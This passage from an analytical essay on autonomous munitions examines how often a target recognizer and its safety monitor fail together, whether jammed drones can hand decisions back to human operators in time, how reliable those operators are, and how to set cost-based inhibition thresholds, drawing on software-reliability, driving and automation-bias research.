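Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a general explanation, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the share of all potential programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers are chosen at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

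P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the product of the two programs' failure rates. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two programs of this kind will fail together more often than the first term alone would indicate.

For example, suppose that 90% of inputs cause no program to fail, but each of the remaining 10% causes half of all programs to fail. A program chosen at random then fails 5% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, of inputs. The true figure is 10% × ½ × ½, or 2.5%, even if the programs were written independently.

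A recognizer and its monitor do different jobs, so different inputs may be hard for them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance of their difficulties.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for the recognizer tend to be hard for the monitor too. In the munition example, it is zero when the misses fall at random and 8% − 2%, or six percentage points, when they cluster. It can also be negative, which means the two miss the same input less often than they would if their misses were independent. A monitor that detects light scattered by haze might have this advantage, because thick haze gives it a strong signal but makes the recognizer's task harder.

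### The case for a simple monitor

Nobody knows the covariance for a real munition. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), Littlewood and Rushby showed that one kind of design doesn't require knowing it. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

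Their method doesn't use the backup's failure rate. It uses the probability that the backup has any design fault that could ever make it fail:

P(both fail) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect).

If the simple channel is perfect, the two channels can't fail together. If it is imperfect, the calculation uses the worst case, in which it fails whenever the complex channel does. A hard case can't make the simple channel more likely to have a fault, because the fault is either there or not whatever situation comes up. The probability that the simple channel has a fault can therefore safely be multiplied by the probability that the complex channel fails.

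Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that the notional munition's visibility monitor has a design fault. If the recognizer is wrong in 20% of cases outside the limits, both would fail in at most 0.2% of those cases. Everyone expects a learned monitor to make some mistakes, so the probability that it is imperfect is 100%, and the bound is 20%, the same as with no monitor. A learned monitor may do much better than that, but its designers would have to show it by testing. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to "quasi-perfect" channels in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but a monitor that misses one case in ten is far from quasi-perfect.

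The bound does not cover every joint failure. A perfect visibility monitor would still miss fresh snow. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for causes that make both channels fail, such as a mistake in the requirements or a fault in a shared part. In their worked example, the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, which gives one joint failure in 100,000 demands. They set C at one in 100,000 too, so shared causes account for half of the total risk. For a munition whose designers may have overlooked a relevant condition, C could easily be more than half.

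Their basic result also assumes that either channel can put the system in a safe state. That is true of a reactor that shuts down, but often not of a munition in flight. Because either channel can trigger a shutdown, the second adds its own false alarms, which in a weapon would be false inhibitions.

An attempt to avoid false alarms can also undo the separation between the recognizer and its monitor. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005 for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and both had faults. The one the system rated healthier couldn't send commands. A separate device measured fuel levels and could warn of a low tank, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its warnings unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers may have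 done this to prevent false alarms. A munition would have the same weakness if it acted on the monitor's alarm only when the recognizer also reported low confidence.

### Monitors that use what the recognizer has learned

Many proposed monitors for learned systems are themselves learned and often share something with the model they check. The monitor in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) receives the same inputs as the component it checks. On a munition with this design, a smeared lens would affect both the recognizer and its monitor.

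Some monitors also share the recognizer's features, the internal measurements it has learned to make of each image. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* why these are a poor basis for detecting unfamiliar objects. Training rewards a classifier only for distinguishing the classes it knows, so it need not learn anything else. The team trained a network on aircraft, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, so it produced similar features for both. A standard detector using those features scored 0.537 at recognizing the dogs as unfamiliar, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

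Detectors that use the classifier's confidence have a similar problem. Li and colleagues tested several on 14 image networks, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. Results improved only slowly with network size. A recognizer trained to distinguish tanks from cars might likewise label a tracked harvester a tank with high confidence, and a detector using the same features would then fail to flag it.

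Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss some of a recognizer's errors, because recognizers also make mistakes on familiar images. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated such a detector in 54 tests, using two types of network and 27 collections of new, altered or deliberately misleading images. In most of the tests, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. That share depends on how many familiar images a test includes.

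The perfect detector would also block many correct answers. When the researchers brightened one set of images, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. Rejecting all the brightened images would have discarded about four correct answers for each wrong one, the same ratio as for the notional munition outside its limits. Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should score a monitor on the errors it catches rather than on how many unusual images it flags.

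They also point out that the ideal monitor depends on the model, because another network would fail on different images. The monitor has to respond to the recognizer's particular weaknesses without sharing them, so a designer can't solve the problem just by making the two as different as possible.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) tries to do this from inside the model. Researchers first identify the features a landing system relies on, and the monitor then discards any answer produced without those features. A normal-looking image can produce a confident answer without them. On a munition, such a monitor might catch an answer based on shadows or background. It would be less likely to catch the harvester if its tracks and hull produced the same features as a tank's.

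### Would a second recognizer help?

A designer could buy a second recognizer from another company and allow an attack only if both choose the same object. This check can't add wrong attacks, since it can only block attacks that the first recognizer would have made. How many wrong attacks it blocks depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

The largest published comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If recognizers behave the same way, a military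 that bought the two best on the market might find their errors less independent than it expected.

Voting doesn't reliably help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The best single model got 90.5% of questions right. A majority vote of 15 models got only 84.3% right, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them.

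These figures measure which wrong answer the models choose. A recognizer that can answer only "target" or "not a target" has one possible wrong answer for each object, so two such recognizers always agree when both are wrong. For a weapon, the important figure is how often both are wrong at once, and *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) suggests that this may rise in bad conditions. It tested models that can process text, images and sound. The overlap between the questions that different models got wrong was 0.17 with clean inputs, 0.42 when the researchers corrupted the text and images, and 0.49 when they also corrupted the sound.

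Some of that rise is probably chance, because when two models each make more errors, more of those errors will coincide even if they are unrelated. Still, two recognizers that rarely failed together in clear air could fail together much more often in haze.

### When a better recognizer weakens the monitor

Measurements of how well a monitor works with one recognizer may not apply after engineers retrain the recognizer. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli demonstrated this with a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor could brake if it detected an imminent collision. The monitor followed good practice: it used no machine learning and relied on a laser sensor that the network didn't use. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on 2,400 trips, with and without the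 monitor.

The table compares the second and fifth versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version drove more safely by itself, but the car as a whole crashed more often. The network had learned to avoid many of the hazards that the monitor handled well, and a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the monitor couldn't prevent. Anyone who assumed that the monitor was as effective as it had been with the second version would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels.

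Even at its best, this very poor driver crashed about once every 3.5 km in ordinary traffic without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is. The monitor reduced crashes for every version, and the fifth version with the monitor was still safer than the first.

The same could happen to the munition. Suppose retraining reduces the recognizer's wrong choices outside the limits from 20 to ten. If it removes only errors that the monitor would have caught, the monitor's success rate on wrong choices drops from 90% to 80%, but the same two wrong attacks get through as before. However, retraining could also introduce new errors. If the monitor misses four of the ten wrong choices, wrong attacks double from two to four, even though the recognizer makes half as many mistakes.

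### What each remedy leaves uncovered

**A different physical sensor** removes the most obvious shared cause. If sunlight blinds a camera, a radar can still measure distance. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies faults that defeat this redundancy. Software can freeze or delay the data before the system combines it, and a calibration error can shift positions while each sensor still appears to work. Sensors on the same airframe also share its power supply and vibration. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. As the simulated car shows, a monitor with its own sensor can still be poorly suited to catching the errors that remain.

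**Direct measurement of conditions** lets the monitor be simple, so designers can use Littlewood and Rushby's result. A visibility reading also doesn't depend on what the recognizer has learned. This seems the strongest remedy for haze, darkness and other conditions that an instrument can measure. It misses conditions that nobody listed and errors that the recognizer makes within its limits. It also depends on the limits being right. If engineers set the minimum visibility at 3 km after tests over unusually plain ground, a faultless monitor will allow attacks in 3.1 km visibility over cluttered ground, where the recognizer does badly.

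Using separate data and separate teams should reduce the mistakes that come from shared images and shared habits. Littlewood and Miller showed that deliberately using different methods lowers the chance of joint failure, which is better than relying on separate teams to differ by chance. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) applies a similar idea to object detectors. Its monitor compares the detector's features with those of a general vision model that other people trained on other data, and can flag missed objects when the detector's own features look normal. But the general model may have learned much less about infrared images of military vehicles, and neither model will have been trained on camouflage that the enemy has just introduced.

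Separate training also doesn't help if both models receive the same bad image. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that groups of AI models can fail together on shared faulty evidence, however different the models are. A designer can't assume that two language models will write recognizer and monitor programs that fail independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that earlier research on such code measured its correctness and variety, but not whether the programs failed independently.

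**Tests scored on joint failures** are the only remedy here that measures the problem directly. Engineers would run the recognizer and monitor on the same cases and count how many of the recognizer's errors the monitor misses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and check software, recommends reporting results separately for each type of fault, because two components can be independent for one type and not for another. It also recommends measuring again whenever either model changes, which would guard against the effect that Terrosi and colleagues found.

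Large differences are fairly easy to detect. If a monitor really missed only 10% of wrong choices, the chance of its missing eight or more out of 20 would be less than one in 1,000, so 100 trials outside the limits could reveal the clustering in the munition example. Showing that a monitor meets a high standard takes many more trials. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of wrong choices, engineers would again need it to catch about 300 wrong choices without a miss. That would take about 1,500 trials if the recognizer were wrong 20% of the time, and about 15,000 if it were wrong 2% of the time.

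Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail. A munition's monitor has an easier standard to meet, because even catching 99% of wrong choices would be a large improvement. However, a test result would apply only to the kinds of conditions tested.

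## Can the weapon hand the decision back to a person in time?

The notional munition can respond to an exceeded limit by reverting to operator designation. This fallback needs a working link, an operator free to answer, enough time, and a picture clear enough to judge from. The war in Ukraine has shown what happens to such links in combat, and experiments on drivers, doctors and volunteers have measured how quickly and how well people respond. There seems to be no public test of all four requirements together on a weapon.

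### When jamming cuts the link

The most widely used attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most uncrewed systems crash or drift off course, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Jamming is often worst close to the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment out to 200 or 300 m. A drone flying at 80 km/h covers that distance in 9 to 14 seconds, so the pilot loses control when a last look at the target would be most useful.

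Engineers responded by letting the drone fly the last part of the attack itself. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that Ukraine developed drones that store an image of a target and home in on it, partly because so many drones were losing their operators' signal. Valle (2026), in the Norwegian news article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, describes drones that pilots still fly by hand until the final stretch, when neural networks take over the steering.

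If such a drone loses its link, its behavior depends on whether the pilot has already chosen a target. If not, the drone may keep flying. The VGI-9, a widely used guidance module, has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction so it can fly out of the jammed area. The TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, also continues along its path until the pilot regains control, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

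If the pilot has chosen a target, the drone usually finishes the attack. DroneXL (2026) reports that a pilot using The Fourth Law's system can designate a target from up to 1,000 m away, and the drone will then strike even if it loses all communication. Kyiv Post quotes a manufacturer's promise that its module will guide the drone to strike "Alone. Without you." That module also lets the pilot abort the mission in flight, but like the Switchblade's wave-off, this presumably needs a working link. An ambulance could pull up beside the target in the 45 seconds a drone takes to cover 1,000 m at 80 km/h.

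Some drones may only hold their course instead of tracking the target, in which case they will hit whatever is in front of them. After watching early footage of "automated" attacks, TWZ concluded that an autopilot was keeping the drone on course after the link failed, possibly with some automatic guidance. Manufacturers seem to have published little about what happens if the software loses its lock on a target, for example when a truck drives behind trees. An adviser to Ukraine's president says that Russian drones that go off target over Kyiv now attack wherever they are (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*).

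Finishing the attack makes military sense. Front-line operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, while The Fourth Law's drone reportedly hits about 80% of the time. But with these drones a person has to decide before the link fails, whereas the notional munition would need a person's decision after conditions have changed.

Jamming can both cut the link and cause the problem that the munition needs help with. If it disrupts satellite navigation, the munition may exceed its limit for navigation error at the same moment that it loses contact with its operator. Suppose the link works 95% of the time in normal conditions and 10% of the time under jamming, and the munition spends 6% of its flight under jamming. The link then works about 90% of the time overall. But if haze or dusk causes 60 of every 100 requests for help and jamming causes the other 40,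 only 61 (57 + 4) reach the operator, while a designer who relied on the overall figure would expect about 90.

A fibre-optic cable avoids jamming because it carries no radio signal. Drones that trail one now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). But a cable limits how far a drone can fly and can snag or break, so it would suit a short attack better than an hour of circling.

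### How quickly do people take over?

The best evidence on response times comes from automated driving. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from an alert or hazard to the driver's first response, such as braking or steering. The 520 average times reported for different groups and conditions averaged 2.72 seconds overall and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

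Some of the differences in drivers' takeover times are useful to a weapon designer. Drivers holding a device, such as a phone, took about 1.3 seconds longer to take over. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when alerts used sound or vibration than when they were purely visual, though few studies tested this. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they had to take over, which suggests that weapon operators should practise.

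Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) warn in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, that a sizeable minority of drivers need much longer than average to take back control. In one experiment they cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds. If those times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for response times, about four in ten drivers would take longer than the average and one in 100 would take more than ten seconds.

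People can be slower still when nothing seems urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Even these ranges may be too optimistic because, as Zhang and colleagues note, studies exclude drivers who never respond from their averages.

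Taking control also doesn't make a situation safe at once. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 2,031 cases on real roads in which a driver took over from a driver-assistance system while closing on the vehicle ahead. Although these drivers were supposed to be watching the road already, in 78.5% of cases the car came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before, measured by time until impact at current speeds.

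Liang and colleagues found that results improve when drivers have somewhat more time than they need, but get worse when the warning comes far too early. Drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm.

Weapon operators may have more training than drivers and may already be watching a screen, which should speed up their first response. But an operator has to work out what an object is, while a driver can often make a situation safer just by braking. Nearly all the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used simulators, and real cars can give quite different results. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, though the drivers were probably trained testers.

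*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), a study of wildlife photographs, estimates that a person needs five to ten seconds to judge a difficult image, which is longer than a driver needs to reach for a pedal. FPV pilots also face signal delays of two to three seconds, according to CSIS. Adding these times and an average driver's response of 2.7 seconds to the detection and turning times used earlier gives a total of 14.6 to 20.6 seconds, while the dive lasts 15 seconds. The munition should therefore pull up before handing the decision to the operator or, better still, hand it over before diving.

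Self-driving cars and some weapons differ most in what happens when nobody responds. The car still has to stop somewhere, but a munition that needs an operator's approval can hold fire and circle until its fuel runs low, so a slow response means a lost target rather than a wrong attack. A ship's gun facing an incoming missile can't safely wait, because the missile may hit the ship.

### How well do people judge the hard cases?

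Learning to defer, described earlier, relies on estimates of how accurate a person will be. Those estimates may be wrong if people behave differently once they know a model has passed them a case. Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 people, who judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs, and a model had deferred on all of them. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model's own guesses were right half the time.

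People who saw only the photograph were right 58.4% of the time. Telling them that the model had deferred raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because they expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. Showing them the model's guess reduced their accuracy. When the guess was wrong and they saw nothing else about the model, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Even without seeing the model's guess, people tended to do worse on the photographs the model had got wrong. They were right on 50.5% of those, compared with 66.3% of the ones it had classified correctly. Volunteers in the same wildlife project had been right about 96% of the time on a broader set of photographs. Although the volunteers were different people, the gap between the two groups suggests that an operator's usual accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on the cases a model hands over.

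The same pattern would make the notional munition's operator much less useful. If the operator judged the 100 opportunities outside the munition's limits as accurately as the participants judged the photographs, the operator would approve about 53 of the 80 sound attacks and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Wrong attacks would halve, but the share of attacks that hit a wrong object would fall only from 20% to 16%. If a wrong attack is ten times as bad as a forgone one, as in the earlier example, the total loss would be 137 units, compared with 200 for letting the munition attack freely and 100 for always holding fire.

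These numbers come from animals in photographs, so they can't predict how a trained soldier would do with vehicles. An operator can also ask for another pass or look at a different drone's video. But the munition's picture may be worse than a photograph. CSIS notes that many FPV drones still send low-resolution analogue video because it is cheap and reliable.

A second experiment shows that a handover can also make people too reluctant to act. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients who were short of breath. The table gives their results for the diagnoses the model tended to get wrong.

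| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred to them | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The wrong predictions misled many clinicians. Withholding them brought unneeded treatments back to normal, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones than they did without any AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, despite instructions to the contrary. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by two points among those who had, though the groups also differed in age and profession.

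An operator might assume that a recognizer abstained because there was no target, and so wrongly hold fire (false inhibition). An operator under fire might instead assume there was one. A sensible display would show which limit the munition had exceeded and hide the recognizer's guess until the operator had made a judgement. The operator would also need to practise with the display.

Each experiment took about half an hour or less, so neither can show whether people lose skill after months of supervising automation. There seems to be little public evidence on whether this happens to weapon operators. If a munition rarely operates outside its validated limits, its operators will get little practice at designating targets in bad conditions unless their unit arranges it.

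### One operator and fifty munitions

Handing a decision back also assumes that somebody is free to make it. A typical FPV strike in Ukraine already involves three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander, according to CSIS. Autonomy is attractive partly because one person could supervise many munitions. But munitions that fly into the same haze will all need that person at once, much as Waymo's cars all needed remote assistance during the San Francisco blackout.

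Suppose every munition sends a request at the same moment, each answer takes ten seconds, and each target stays in view for a minute.

| Munitions per operator | Time until the last answer | Answered within a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 1 |
| 5 | 50 seconds | 5 |
| 10 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 6 |
| 20 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 6 |
| 50 | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 6 |

At ten seconds per request, the operator answers six requests in the first minute, however many munitions are waiting. Ten seconds is optimistic, because it leaves no time to switch between video feeds or work out where each munition is.

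The queue may never clear if the haze persists. Suppose 50 munitions each find one object every five minutes, a tenth of those objects normally fall outside the limits, and the operator takes 10 seconds to answer each request. The operator normally receives five requests every five minutes, which take 50 seconds in total. When haze covers the whole area, all 50 objects need a decision. That is 500 seconds of work every 300 seconds, so the queue grows by 20 requests every five minutes. In a clear-weather trial, one operator would have seemed more than enough.

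The operator could keep up by spending six seconds on each request, but would then have less time to notice that a "tank" is a harvester. Adding a second operator would help more. Software could also show requests from the munitions with the least fuel first, or drop a request once the target leaves the camera's view.

Stopping many munitions is much easier than approving their attacks. An operator can order all 50 to hold fire with a single command, provided it reaches them, but designating 50 targets takes 50 separate judgements. If the munitions hold fire by default, an overloaded operator loses targets. If they attack unless the operator objects, the 44 requests still waiting after a minute could lead to 44 attacks nobody reviewed. There seems to be no public experiment with one operator and many munitions, so real performance could be better or worse than this estimate.

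### When does the person make a difference?

Handing the decision back to a person works best when a munition leaves its validated conditions early in the flight and has fuel to spare. For example, dusk might fall while a single munition is circling outside the jammed area. Its operator could study the target for several minutes, perhaps with video from a reconnaissance drone's infrared camera, and the munition would hold fire until it received an answer. The drone's video would help because it gives the operator information that the recognizer didn't have.

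If the operator has only a few seconds and sees the same grey picture with the recognizer's label, handing the decision back mostly moves responsibility to the operator, who has little chance of correcting the recognizer. The record would still show that a person approved the attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still relied on the software's wrong label.

Weapons with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which makes it hard to establish who was responsible (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Since a munition's own recordings don't survive an attack, the control station should keep a copy of each picture and record the operator's answer and how long the operator had to respond.

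To test whether the operator helps, engineers can run trials in haze and under jamming, with as many munitions per operator as a unit would use in combat. They would count the wrong attacks the operator stops and the sound ones the operator rejects or misses. If the results are no better than those of always holding fire, the munition should hold fire without referring the decision to the operator.

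## Where should the inhibition threshold be set?

A designer can enforce the munition's 3 km visibility limit strictly or loosely. Stricter enforcement prevents more wrong attacks but also blocks more correct ones. The best setting depends on how bad each kind of error is and how often the munition leaves its validated conditions.

### The expected-cost rule

Decision theory has a standard answer, which is to choose the response with the lowest expected cost given the evidence. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states it for classifiers, using a table that gives a cost for each combination of decision and true state. The expected cost of a decision is the sum, over all the true states, of

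P(state | evidence) × cost(decision, state).

Elkan also warns that cost tables can be "economically incoherent". For example, a military would count the same money twice if it counted the munition's price as a cost of attacking and again as a saving from holding fire.

The rule becomes simpler with only two options. Let W be the cost of attacking a wrong object and F the cost of forgoing a sound attack, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. The munition should hold fire if

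P(wrong | reading) × W > P(sound | reading) × F.

Bayes' theorem turns this into

P(reading | wrong) ÷ P(reading | sound) > (F ÷ W) × P(sound) ÷ P(wrong).

The left side is a likelihood ratio, which is how often the monitor gives this reading when the recognizer has picked a wrong object, divided by how often it does so when the pick is correct. The right side is the threshold, which falls as wrong attacks become more harmful and rises as they become rarer. Chow's rule makes the same comparison using the recognizer's confidence.

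A munition could use both kinds of evidence. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best rule adds the risk of error on a familiar image to a weighted measure of how unfamiliar the image is. The munition might hold fire on an image that is slightly doubtful on both counts, even if it would pass either check alone. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023), the weights depend on the costs, on the share of cases the system may reject, and on the share that are familiar. A weapon designer would have to guess the share of familiar cases, because nobody knows in advance how often a war will produce unfamiliar images.

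### When is a monitor worth having?

Suppose the notional munition's monitor catches 90% of the 100 opportunities outside the limits and wrongly trips on 5% of the 900 inside them. It then stops 90 attacks outside the limits and 45 inside them. The results below assume that its misses fall at random.

| | Wrong attacks prevented | Sound attacks forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the limits | 18 | 72 |
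| Inside the limits | 0 | 45 |
| All | 18 | 117 |

The monitor prevents 18 wrong attacks but forgoes 117 correct ones, so it is worth having only if a wrong attack is at least 6.5 times as bad as a forgone one. If its misses cluster on the recognizer's hard cases, as in the earlier example, it prevents only 12 wrong attacks and the break-even ratio rises to about 10.

Even when the monitor raises no alarm, the munition makes 863 sound attacks and two wrong ones. Anyone who thinks a wrong attack is more than about 430 times as bad as forgoing a sound one therefore shouldn't launch this munition, with or without the monitor.

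The break-even ratio also depends on the base rate, which is how often the munition is outside its limits. If only 20 of the 1,000 opportunities are outside, the same monitor prevents 3.6 wrong attacks on average and forgoes about 63 sound ones. The ratio rises to about 18 because most of the alarms now come from inside the limits. Since the base rate can change with the weather, a monitor may be worth having in a foggy autumn but not in a clear summer.

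Designers can usually adjust how readily a monitor trips. The table compares three invented settings, with the original setting in the middle. Losses are measured in units of one forgone attack.

| Setting | Trips outside limits | Trips inside limits | Total cost if W is 5 | If W is 20 | If W is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Loose | 60% | 1% | 97 | 217 | 857 |
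| Standard | 90% | 5% | 127 | 157 | 317 |
| Strict | 98% | 20% | 260 | 266 | 298 |

Each setting is best at one of the three values of W. The standard setting beats having no monitor once W exceeds 6.5, but it beats the loose setting only once W exceeds 10, because it forgoes 60 more sound attacks than the loose setting does to prevent 6 more wrong ones. A designer should therefore compare each setting with the next one, not only with having no monitor.

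Measurements on real monitors show the same pattern. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) calls the harm a monitor prevents "safety gain", the harm that remains "residual hazard", and the useful operation it blocks "availability cost". Dario and colleagues measured all three for their runway detector, which was wrong on about 20% of ordinary test images.

| Monitors in use | Errors stopped, % of images | Correct answers rejected, % of images | Rejected per error stopped |
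|---|---|---|---|
| Check inside the model | 4.0 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Plus flight-path rules | 7.4 | 20.3 | 2.7 |
| Plus image checks | 9.7 | 31.1 | 3.2 |

Adding the flight-path rules rejects four correct answers for each additional error it stops, and adding the image checks rejects 4.7. If an error were 4.5 times as bad as a rejected correct answer, using two monitors would be best, though using all three would still be better than using none.

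These ratios are low mainly because the detector was wrong so often. If it had been wrong on only 2% of images, and the three monitors had rejected the same shares of wrong and correct answers, they would have rejected about 40 correct answers for each error they stopped. Even at the current ratios, Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability a critical limitation and too high for safety-critical use.

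### When the fallback does harm

The calculation so far assumes that the lost attack is the only downside of holding fire, but excessive caution can have other effects. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), a study of overcautious automated driving, describes a Waymo car that got stuck in the middle of a road and forced other vehicles into the oncoming lane. To include such effects, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends evaluating the whole system by running the same scenarios with and without the monitor.

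Let H be the extra harm that an average inhibition does, compared with letting the attack go ahead. The notional monitor trips 135 times, so it is worth having only if

18 × W > 117 × F + 135 × H.

If H is half of F, the break-even ratio rises from 6.5 to about 10. If H is more than 13% of W, no ratio is high enough, because only 18 of the 135 inhibitions prevent a wrong attack and the harm from the other 117 outweighs that benefit.

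Suppose a wrong attack kills one person. If an inhibited munition lands with a live warhead on farmland, where an average of 0.006 people are within its danger area, the break-even ratio rises only slightly, to 6.8. If it lands on a town, where six people are within that area, the monitor does more harm than good. A disarming mechanism that works 99% of the time would bring the ratio back down to about 12.

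Some fallbacks also make a false alarm less serious. If the munition can circle until the air clears and still make half of the attacks it would otherwise have forgone, the break-even ratio falls from 6.5 to about 3.3. That suggests using two thresholds. The munition could start circling on weak evidence, because circling is easy to reverse, but disarm itself only on stronger evidence.

### Who decides how bad each error is?

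The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study of friendly fire for the US Congress, explains why different forces treat an unidentified aircraft differently. An aircraft carrier's defenders must assume that it may be hostile until they have evidence that it is friendly. Forces defending a wide area need positive evidence that it is hostile before they fire. In the rule, F is very high for the carrier because one missile could kill many of its crew. For a munition searching near a village, W is high, and F may be low because another weapon can often attack the same target later.

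The threshold should depend on how common missiles and friendly aircraft are, as well as on the harm from each kind of error. In Iraq in 2003, there were about 4,550 friendly flights for each ballistic missile that the Patriot units engaged. Suppose a wrong shot kills two people, as with the Tornado, and a missed missile kills 28, as at Dhahran. Missing a missile is then 14 times as deadly as a wrong shot. Dividing 4,550 by 14 gives 325, so a crew should fire only if a missile would be at least 325 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to produce the evidence they have.

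This estimate is crude, because a flight may never come near a battery and most missiles don't kill 28 people. But the Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion without numbers. It reasoned that when American forces control the air, an unidentified aircraft is probably friendly, so its failure to answer an IFF query probably doesn't justify firing.

Caution can endanger soldiers too. DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (1999), a US military news story, quotes an Army major who said that troops who wait until they are close enough to be sure of an enemy have lost their advantage. The Office of Technology Assessment drew the trade-off as a curve. As rules on firing become stricter, fewer soldiers die from friendly fire and more die from enemy fire, so total losses are lowest somewhere in between. It called the relative weight of the two kinds of casualty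 a "difficult policy question". The curve leaves out civilians, such as a farmer on a tractor who is attacked by mistake. Only the unit that launched the munition has a say in the setting, and it suffers most of the harm when an attack is forgone.

In practice, several people share the decision. Engineers choose the monitor's trigger point, and commanders decide when to launch. A Defense Science Board report on combat identification leaves the rules of engagement to the field commander, "depending on the situation". The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* adds that accurate targeting doesn't relieve commanders of responsibility for how they fight.

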